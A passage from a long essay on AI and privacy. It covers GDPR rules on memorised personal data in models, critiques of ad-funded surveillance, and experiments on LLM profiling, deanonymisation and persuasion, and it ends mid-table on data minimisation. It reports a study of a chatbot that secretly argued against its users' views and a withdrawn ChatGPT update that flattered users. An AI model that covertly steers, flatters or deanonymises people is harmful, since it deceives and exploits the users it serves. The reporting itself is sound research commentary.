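- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This involves weighing cost, available technology and who has access, so a model on a company's internal network may pass when the same model would fail if anyone could download it. The controller has to supply the evidence (Velli, 2024).

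This approach fits the research much better than Hamburg's, because memorisation varies so much between models and between kinds of data. But it is vague, because the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". A figure is needed because the phone number with a 1 per cent chance looks safe after one question but not after 300. A developer that reports only the standard 50-token test has not really answered either part.

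It will be hard for general chatbots to pass this test. Staufer and colleagues found that commercial models could state famous people's religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with a precision above 80 per cent. If a model gives such facts about people in its training data to anyone who asks, the likelihood of obtaining them is not insignificant. That wouldn't show that the model holds information relating to the woman with epilepsy. She would still have to prove that it does, which remains difficult.

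### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

The answer also affects businesses that build on other companies' models. In Hamburg's view, a developer that broke the law during training is responsible for that breach, and a company that later uses the model is unaffected. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* describes a competing view that if anyone could extract personal data from a model, a provider must check how the model was trained before using it. The law firm notes that this would take considerable effort.

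The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- **The developer uses its own model, which still contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training also taints the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts against it in the balancing test.
- **Another company uses a model that still contains personal data.** That company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach.
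- **The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it.** The earlier breach then doesn't affect the later use, and the GDPR applies only to new personal data, such as users' prompts.

The third rule gives developers a strong incentive to reduce memorisation, but it also lets them keep the benefit of data they had no right to use, provided that nobody can extract the data from the model. A regulator could still fine them for the training itself. The EDPB says that in serious cases a regulator could even order a developer to erase the model, which matters because individual memorised items are so difficult to remove.

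### What two court rulings add

In November 2025 a Munich regional court held in GEMA v OpenAI, a copyright case, that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights could be infringing copies, as could the lyrics in its answers. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal, so it may be overturned.

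If it does, Hamburg's argument about tokens will look weak, because a German court will have accepted that weights can contain a text even though they store it only as numbers. The argument about effort would still hold, because the test under the GDPR is whether someone could realistically connect information with a person, whereas the test in copyright law is whether a work has been copied. Popular lyrics, like popular novels, are also among the easiest texts to extract.

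EDPS v SRB, the 2025 Court of Justice ruling that the Council's Article 25a partly restates, is about that connection. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that winds up failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor said the agency should have told the commenters that it would share their comments with Deloitte.

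The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, but that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for everyone. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could reasonably identify the authors. The agency's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments. Because the agency could identify the authors, it had to tell them who would receive the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

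The case was not about AI, but it suggests that the same weights could be personal data for one company and not for another. A developer that keeps its training set can match an extracted sentence to the forum thread and the woman's username. A business that only downloads the model may not know whose sentence it is, or whether it is real. The weights might then not be personal data for that business, unless the model also supplies a name or the sentence is easy to trace online. The developer would still have duties to the woman, because they began when its crawler copied her post.

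## The argument that surveillance-based business models undermine agency

Even if a model has kept nothing of the woman's forum post, the company that runs it can learn a great deal about her from what she types, and can earn money by acting on it. Critics say this way of making money damages people's agency as well as their privacy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that lives on advertising earns more the better it can predict and influence what its users do.
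2. Its predictions improve with more data about those users.
3. Influence is cheapest when it bypasses deliberation, because people who stop to think may say no.
4. The company therefore profits from weakening its users' agency.

There is good evidence that predicting people's behavior makes money and relies on data. It is much less certain that bypassing deliberation is the cheapest way to influence people. The conclusion also holds only if neither competition nor the law makes bypassing deliberation expensive.

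### How prediction earns money

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. A shorter article on the same theme (Zuboff, 2019) starts with Google's early years. Google logged people's searches and used the logs to improve its search engine, which benefited the people who had supplied the data. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and in 2001 Google also began using the logs to match ads to users.

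Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data that companies collect beyond what a service needs. Companies turn this data into "prediction products", calculations of what people will do now, soon and later, which they sell to other businesses. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

The arithmetic of online ads explains why a prediction is worth money. If an advertiser pays only when somebody clicks:

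expected income from showing an ad = price per click × probability of a click

At €2 per click, showing the ad to someone with a 1 per cent chance of clicking is worth 2 cents, and at 3 per cent it is worth 6 cents. The company can triple its income by finding a person who is already more likely to click, or by making the same person more likely to click.

Zuboff argues that companies started by finding likely buyers and now increasingly shape what people do. They gathered more data, then more varied data from homes, cars and bodies, and eventually learned that the surest way to predict behaviour is to intervene in it. Zuboff cites the game Pokémon Go, in which shops and restaurants paid to have players led to their doors. In The Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff says this takes away people's "right to the future tense", meaning their ability to picture a future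 for themselves and act towards it.

More data improves predictions, though usually with diminishing returns, as with language models. An advertiser who knows someone is reading about tents can guess that they might want a sleeping bag without seeing ten years of their purchases. A company can make money from ads without detailed user profiles, but it may well earn more with them.

The critic Evgeny Morozov doubts that data drives these companies. His 2019 review of Zuboff's book, *Capitalism's new clothes*, argues that they want long-term profit, like all companies, and collect data where it helps, according to a Spanish summary by cristobalrn (2021). Uber lost billions of dollars a year trying to outlast its rivals, which is hard to explain as a hunt for behavioural surplus. Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* adds that Google's profits depend on showing other people's web pages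 in its results without paying for them, which Zuboff's 704-page book covers in two sentences.

Morozov's objection is a fair correction to the idea that surveillance has replaced profit as the aim of business. The argument about advertising still mostly holds, because a company that profits from ads has a reason to predict and influence its users. The objection matters more for the remedy of giving up ads, since a company that does so will look for profit somewhere else.

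### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Advertisers have always tried to influence people, so the critics need to say which kinds of influence are objectionable. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) objects to manipulation, which it defines as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

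Suppose a company wants the woman with epilepsy to pay for an app that records seizures. It could persuade her by explaining that the app produces a chart her neurologist can read, a benefit she can weigh against the price. Her insurer could coerce her by threatening to end her cover unless she installs it. She would know what was happening, but she would have only one sensible option. The company could manipulate her by working out from her messages that she is most frightened on the night after a seizure, and sending the offer then without her knowing why it came at that moment.

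Lying is one form of manipulation, on this account, because it works by planting a belief that the person doesn't know is false. Nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level may be manipulating its customers, though perhaps for a good enough reason.

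Digital services make hidden influence easier because they record people's weaknesses and can change what each person sees in real time. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target ads.

The definition is hard to apply to automated systems. Software that learns to increase clicks may learn to show ads to certain people when they are tired and spend more, even if no engineer intended this or knew about it. Susser and colleagues require intention, so on a strict reading nobody has manipulated those people, yet the effect on them is the same. Labeling an ad doesn't rule out hidden influence either, because the reason for its timing can stay hidden.

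Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that manipulation doesn't always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which prompts users to question their habits and pursue only goals they endorse on reflection. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated Cordula, even though she acts for reasons she fully accepts.

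This is a weak counterexample, because the app seems to do openly what Cordula wanted it to do. But Klenk and Hancock sensibly conclude from it that evidence of a service's hidden influence is not by itself evidence that its users have lost control of their choices, so researchers have to test for that separately.

### Whether bypassing deliberation pays

Zuboff supports the claim that changing people's behaviour is profitable largely with remarks from people in the industry. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for instance, said that even if the technology works on only 5 per cent of people, those people have done something they otherwise wouldn't have. Morozov objects in his review that Zuboff draws her main conclusions from what executives say. Such remarks are good evidence of what companies want but poor evidence of what they can do, because people who sell influence have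 an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

In a thread that Boing Boing (2020) republished, the writer Cory Doctorow more bluntly denies that big technology companies have built a "mind-control ray" and argues that their power comes from monopoly. If the dominant search engine serves wrong answers, people believe them because that is where everybody looks. Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run, so the Chinese government could get privacy apps removed by giving Apple an order. He still considers the data these companies hold dangerous, because someone could use it to compromise political opponents.

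Experiments are needed to show how much personalised messages change behaviour, but bypassing deliberation can't always be the cheapest way to influence customers. Someone with a burst pipe will gladly read an ad for a plumber, and the plumber gains nothing by hiding anything. Hidden influence is more likely to be profitable when a well-informed customer would often refuse, as with high-interest loans, gambling, or subscriptions that people forget to cancel. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for such products than for advertising in general.

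Defenders of advertising also point out that it pays for services people value and might not be able to afford. In a 2018 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much money they would want in return for giving it up for four weeks. The typical answer was about $100. Allcott and colleagues then paid some of them to do it. Those who stopped reported slightly higher wellbeing, and they used Facebook about a fifth less after the four weeks ended. People do value the free service highly, but some of their use seems to be a habit they are content to lose after a break.

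Whether a company profits from exploiting its users also depends on whether they can leave. Exploiting their weak moments is risky if they can move to a rival in five minutes, but carries very little risk if their friends, files and years of messages are all in one place. Monopoly makes Zuboff's conclusion more likely to be true, so accepting Doctorow's diagnosis doesn't mean rejecting hers. The security researcher Bruce Schneier took a similar view, writing "I think it's both" about the two explanations in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020).

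### What people stop reading and asking

People can lose some freedom even when nobody tries to influence them. The woman with epilepsy might decide not to ask a chatbot whether her medicine could affect a pregnancy, because she doesn't know who will see the question. The EDPB worries about this chilling effect.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the American government was monitoring. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism then fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method, although reading them was legal. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect on Google, where people searched less for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the government.

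These studies measured reactions to state surveillance at a time when it was heavily covered in the news. Advertisers can't arrest people as governments can, so the effect of commercial tracking is probably weaker. People also tell chatbots an enormous amount, which suggests that many of them aren't holding back much. But chat logs don't include the questions people decided not to ask, so a company that looked only at its own data would underestimate the problem.

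A chilling effect depends on what people believe about a service. People who distrust a company may hold back even if it never looks at their chats, while a company that studies every word could avoid the effect by keeping quiet about it. Being honest about data collection can therefore make people more guarded, which gives companies a good reason to collect less data but doesn't justify disclosing less about what they collect.

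### Why consent does not solve the problem

Companies usually answer these worries by saying that their users consented. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that consent doesn't give people meaningful control, because too many organisations collect data for anyone to manage their privacy with each one. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading the privacy policy of every website an average American visited would take more than 200 hours a year.

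Reading a privacy policy is not enough to judge the harm of agreeing to it. People would also need to know what other data the company will later combine with theirs and what its algorithms will infer. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove notes that the benefit of agreeing is immediate, whereas the harm is vague and far in the future.

In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over location data processed between 2018 and 2020. The deputy commissioner said people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to "influence them with ads" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). The complaints that led to the inquiry drew on research into how Google's screens steered people towards leaving tracking on. Google said the case concerned old policies that it had since updated.

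A court in Lagos, Nigeria, held that accepting Meta's terms of service is not the same as agreeing to be profiled for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). Meta can appeal.

Better consent would have helped in both cases, but it can't help when one person's data reveals something about another. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the point of collecting data in a digital economy is to relate people to one another as members of groups. In an essay for the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she imagines agreeing to let Google collect her data. Google learns that she is a woman, a millennial, a cat lover and someone who lets her phone battery die. It can then use this information to profile other people who fit those descriptions, without their consent.

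The same could happen with epilepsy. If a few thousand people with the condition let a company study their chats, the company could learn which everyday questions are more common among people who have it, and so recognise the condition in the woman who refused. Paying the volunteers for their data would not prevent this.

Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable, instead of leaving it to millions of separate agreements. This addresses the problem better than another consent form would. But a majority might approve the profiling of a minority, so people would still need individual rights that a vote can't remove.

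### Advertising and memory in AI assistants

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in August. As of October, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, may see ads below an answer, while the more expensive plans have none. OpenAI selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes" and considers advertisers' bids when ranking the ads.

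ChatGPT now earns some of its money by predicting what users will respond to, and it uses more data to do so. When personalisation is on, OpenAI can draw on past chats and ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts and earlier conversations that the chatbot uses to tailor its answers. When personalisation is off, OpenAI uses the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location.

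There is much less sign that OpenAI tries to bypass deliberation. It labels the ads, lets users ask why they are seeing one, keeps ads away from politics and health, and says it doesn't optimise for time spent. In March it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. That is encouraging but can't rule out manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because people don't lose trust over an influence they haven't noticed.

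The separation between ads and answers matters more than any other safeguard. People know to be sceptical of an ad, but they ask a chatbot for advice because they expect it to serve their interests. If a company let advertisers' money affect which bicycle the chatbot recommended, most users would be unable to detect it. OpenAI says it runs ads on separate systems from the chatbot. Outsiders can compare the answers that paying and non-paying users get, but they can't inspect those systems.

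In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbot to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for ads. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and elsewhere users could adjust their ad preferences but not opt out.

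On Susser and colleagues' account, Meta's arrangement is the more worrying of the two. When an ad for boots appears directly below a conversation about hiking, the user can easily tell why it's there. If the same ad appears in another app three days later, the user may not connect it with the conversation, and so can't consider that link when deciding whether to buy.

The record that makes an assistant helpful would also make it good at steering its user. If the woman's assistant remembers that she can't drive and that poor sleep brings on her seizures, it can plan a train journey with a full night's sleep beforehand. She can then do more of what she wants with less effort, so personalised AI can increase a person's agency. But the same record might show that she agrees to things more readily when she is exhausted, which the assistant could use to influence her.

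The important questions are what the company uses the record to achieve and whether she would still accept this if she saw how it worked. She would presumably be happy to learn that the assistant had chosen a later train because of her sleep, but much less happy to learn that it had waited until she was tired to offer her an upgrade. ChatGPT's Temporary Chats are a partial safeguard because they don't use its memory or show ads, but someone who always uses them also loses the benefits of memory.

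### Subscriptions and public funding

Zuboff hopes that companies will compete by offering services without surveillance, since surveys show that people reject surveillance practices once they understand them. Some companies already offer such services. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads, and it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers.

A subscription removes the advertiser, so the company no longer gains from predicting what its users will buy from others. But it still gains from predicting which customers are about to leave and influencing them to stay, so it can still profit from bypassing their deliberation. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

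A chatbot can also serve its users badly by being too agreeable. In April 2025, ten months before it introduced ads, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter both subscribers and free users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Doctorow warns that under a monopoly, people are the product whether or not they pay. ChatGPT Go fits this description fairly well, since its customers pay and may still see ads. Users of the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation, but Go customers have to switch plans to avoid ads. The Free plan's opt-out is still valuable, because without it only people with money could avoid the ads.

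Morozov's objection also applies to subscriptions. If Google charged for searches and dropped its ads, it would still depend on web pages it doesn't pay for, and its control over how people find information might even grow. A chatbot with no ads may have trained on the woman's forum post just as an ad-funded one did. Subscriptions change the company's reasons for steering its users without making its use of training data any fairer.

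Public funding weakens the profit motive further. In September 2025 two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded language model that anyone can download. Its makers don't depend on advertising or subscriptions. Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation runs mainly on donations, shows that a very large service can survive without ads, although answering a question with a language model costs far more than serving a web page.

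A public body could still have its own reasons to steer people, for example towards a vaccine or away from claiming a benefit. The chilling effect might also be worse, because the readers in Penney's study were reacting to government surveillance. A public chatbot would need to keep users' questions from other state agencies, and people would have to believe that it did.

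## What experiments show about profiling and personalised persuasion

The argument that companies profit from weakening people's agency assumes that knowing a person makes them easier to influence. This requires that software can infer facts about people from what they write, that messages based on those facts persuade better than ordinary ones, and that the persuasion changes what people do. Researchers have tested all three, and the evidence is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

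### Deducing facts from ordinary writing

Attribute inference means deducing an undisclosed fact about a person from what they disclose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection on their commute, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

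Staab and colleagues read 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and recorded eight kinds of fact about the writers, such as age, location and income. They then asked nine language models to deduce the same facts from the comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 per cent) and least accurate on income (62.5 per cent). The researchers estimate that using a model costs about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

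GPT-4 would probably have done worse on a random stranger, because Staab and colleagues chose forums where people tend to reveal such things and left out facts they weren't reasonably sure of themselves. They also didn't check with the writers, so a "right" answer is one that matched a careful human reader's. But GPT-4 is now very old, and its successors are probably better at this.

Deleting names doesn't stop a model from inferring personal details. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. When a comment stated a fact outright, the anonymiser cut accuracy from 85 to 44 per cent. When human readers had needed to reason their way to the fact, accuracy fell only from 78 to 64 per cent. Software can recognise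 "Melbourne" as a place name and delete it, but "hook turn" looks like any other phrase about driving. If a developer removed the username and town from the epilepsy forum post, the woman's other posts might still mention the bus she now takes or the local nickname for the hospital.

Attribute inference also works on text outside the model's training data, so training a model to memorise less does not prevent it.

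### Putting a name to an anonymous account

A few deduced facts can be enough to identify someone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from the users' posts and gave the remaining text to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

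In a second test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. When they accepted only very confident answers, their system found 45.1 per cent of the matching accounts, and 99 per cent of its answers were right. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who linked to their LinkedIn profiles were easier to identify than most. Their results for Reddit users who discussed films show that people are also easier to identify when they have written more. The researchers split each user's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match them again. With 90 per cent of their proposed matches correct, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, but 48.1 per cent of those who had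 mentioned ten or more. People who post only once are still fairly hard to trace, but that may no longer be true after ten years of posting on a forum.

The 99 per cent figure also depends on everyone in the test having an account in the pool. Suppose someone searches for 10,000 people, of whom only 1,000 have accounts. At the rates in the test, the system would find about 450 of those 1,000. It gave wrong answers for roughly 0.46 per cent of the people it looked for, so it would also produce about 46 wrong answers. Around one answer in eleven would therefore be wrong, and possibly more, since a system may well guess wrongly more often when there is no right answer to find. An employer who used such a tool to check job applicants would sometimes attribute the epilepsy post to a woman who had not written it.

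The Council's proposed Article 25a would put coded posts outside the GDPR for a developer who can't identify their authors. If identifying an author takes a few dollars and a few minutes, as these results suggest, fewer developers can honestly say they have no realistic way to do it.

### Whether a profile makes a message more persuasive

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold short online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher when they faced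 GPT-4 with these facts than when they faced a person without them.

That comparison changes both the debater and the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts isolates the effect of the data. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the facts, so if half of the participants would have moved without personalisation, about 60 per cent would move with it. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds, so the trial can't establish that the personal facts helped.

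In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers gave the personalised models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the average effect of personalisation was roughly the gain associated with one or two extra claims.

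The results of the two trials are compatible. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each kind of opponent, too few to rule out an effect as small as the one in the British trial. The format may also have made a difference. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing an argument to suit the person mattered more. A model that can make 25 claims in a conversation will probably include one that persuades the listener, even with no information about them. People in a free conversation also soon explain what they think, which gives even the "unpersonalised" model a good deal of information about them.

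Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions other large studies in which targeting added little to a strong general prompt. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which personalisation alone could do worse than a simple message but worked well when used to choose which statistics to present.

However, the trials tested fairly crude profiles. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes Labour is very different from having two years of their private conversations. The trials also didn't test timing, such as offering a seizure-tracking app the night after a seizure, although this sort of influence worries critics most. And they measured political opinions, which people may defend harder than their choices about what to buy.

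### Why AI persuades well without a profile

AI systems are now very persuasive even when they know almost nothing about the person they are talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average once the researchers had allowed for chance.

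The difference seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

*Just the Facts* (2026) examined how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The AI lost much of its effect only when it had to argue without evidence. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect.

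This is partly good news for agency. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and an AI that persuades by presenting evidence at least resembles this. But people have to be able to check the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. In the 2025 trial, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who changes their mind because of thirty plausible claims, several of them false, has not really been given reasons they could inspect, even if nobody used their personal data.

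### Whether the effects last and change behaviour

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Most trials guarantee that people receive the message, because participants have agreed to talk about a subject that somebody else picked, which is unusual outside a trial.

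Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of the third had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

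In a trial of this size, an effect as small as 0.034 could be due to chance. The most likely reason for the gap is that people rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so the secret arguments had few chances to work. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. That is fair for politics but less reassuring about shopping, because people often ask chatbots what to buy, and a company that wanted to steer them would have many chances.

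Persuasive effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, as a test of behaviour. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. People also give more freely from a bonus they have just received than from their salary.

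Results from elections are more mixed. Smithsonian Magazine reported on a trial in which American voters wrote down why they preferred their candidate, and researchers gave these reasons to a chatbot before it talked with them for about six minutes. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points the other way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, although advertisements can also reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation.

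In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and there is no evidence that they are. This is a reasonable argument against large effects, but it can't rule out small ones, which would go unnoticed in an election result with many other causes.

### Switching off personalised feeds and advertising

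Field experiments avoid some of these problems, because they change a real service for people who already use it. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of their personalised one for three months around the US election. These users spent much less time on the two services. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes and knowledge didn't detectably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed during part of that period, so the comparison may not represent how the feed usually works.

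In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users of X to either the personalised or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the personalised feed moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, but those who switched away from it didn't move back. This seems to be partly because the personalised feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch. Turning off a personalised system may therefore reveal little about the effects it has already had.

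Personal data matters for sales. Tianshu Sun and colleagues stopped the Chinese shopping company Alibaba from using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for a random group of customers. Clicks on the recommendations fell by about three quarters and purchases through them by about four fifths. Customers were also worse off, because they had to search for products that the homepage would otherwise have shown them. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues ran a similar test on Meta's advertising. Without data from other websites and apps, the typical advertiser's cost of gaining a new customer rose by roughly a third.

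These results support the first half of Zuboff's argument, that predictions about people are worth money. But recommendations can increase sales by showing people what they were already looking for or by pushing them into purchases they later regret, and neither experiment was designed to distinguish between the two.

A nine-year experiment at Facebook gives more direct evidence about users' welfare. The company showed no ads to a random 0.5 per cent of its users, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of them Meta employees, asked people with and without ads how much money they would want to give up Facebook for a month. The typical answer was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups. Either the ads bothered people very little or their usefulness made up for the annoyance. But the answers measured how much people valued Facebook, and someone who had spent far too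 much because of its ads might still value it highly. The experiment also compared ads with no ads, so it can't isolate the effect of targeting.

Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri and colleagues compared products in targeted ads with similar ones that people could find by searching. The advertised products tended to cost more and to come from lower-quality sellers. If that holds generally, people who buy through targeted ads save time but pay somewhat more.

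### Control, or small effects on many people

None of these experiments supports the strong claim that companies can use profiles to control what people do. The effects that researchers can attribute to personalisation are mostly small. In a campaign that critics often cite as a success, Sandra Matz and colleagues matched Facebook ads for beauty products to women's personalities. Women who saw a matching ad were about one and a half times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, but the ads reached more than three million people and led to only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Facebook's software also helped decide who saw which ad, so some of the difference may not have come from the matching.

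The weaker claim that small effects can matter when a company reaches enough people is much easier to defend. If a popular chatbot shifted opinion by 1 percentage point among 40 million voters, that would be 400,000 people, enough to decide a close election. Each voter would keep nearly all of their agency, so the harm would be mainly to the fairness of the election. Such a shift would also require the company to push everyone in the same direction without a rival pushing back.

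Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If personalised offers do nothing to 99 customers and lead one gambler to lose a month's wages, the average loss is small. A trial with volunteers would probably miss that person, because it is short, the stakes are low and ethics committees rightly don't let researchers tempt gamblers.

An eight-week trial also can't show what happens after eight years, when an assistant remembers most of someone's decisions and the person is used to following its advice. The effects could accumulate, as the new accounts did on X, or people could learn to ignore the advice, as they did with banner ads. A company with an assistant and an advertising business could find out by switching off personalised ads for a random group of users for several years, then comparing what that group and other users bought and how much of it they regretted. Facebook's ad-free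 group shows that such an experiment is possible, but outside researchers can't run one without the company's help.

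## Training with less personal data

If a developer never collects a forum post, its model can't repeat the post, and nobody can complain that the developer took it unfairly. But training on less personal data does little to stop a company from steering its users, because a chatbot can still build a profile of them from what they type.

The GDPR tells developers to use only the personal data they need, but it gives no method for working out how much that is.

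### Turning necessity into a calculation

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat the question as an optimisation problem. The developer chooses a task, trains a model on the full table of data, and then looks for the smallest set of entries that produces a model almost as good:

keep as few entries as possible, provided that
error after deletion − error with all the data ≤ α

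The developer measures both errors on the full table. The tolerance, α, is the loss of quality the developer will accept. Each entry counts separately, so the developer may keep one person's salary and delete another's.

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan, and has records of four past borrowers.

| Borrower | Age | Salary | Years in job | Health condition | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
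| Anna | 34 | €52,000 | 6 | None | Yes |
| Ben | 51 | €48,000 | 2 | Asthma | Yes |
| Carla | 29 | €21,000 | 5 | None | No |
| David | 45 | €19,500 | 3 | Epilepsy | No |

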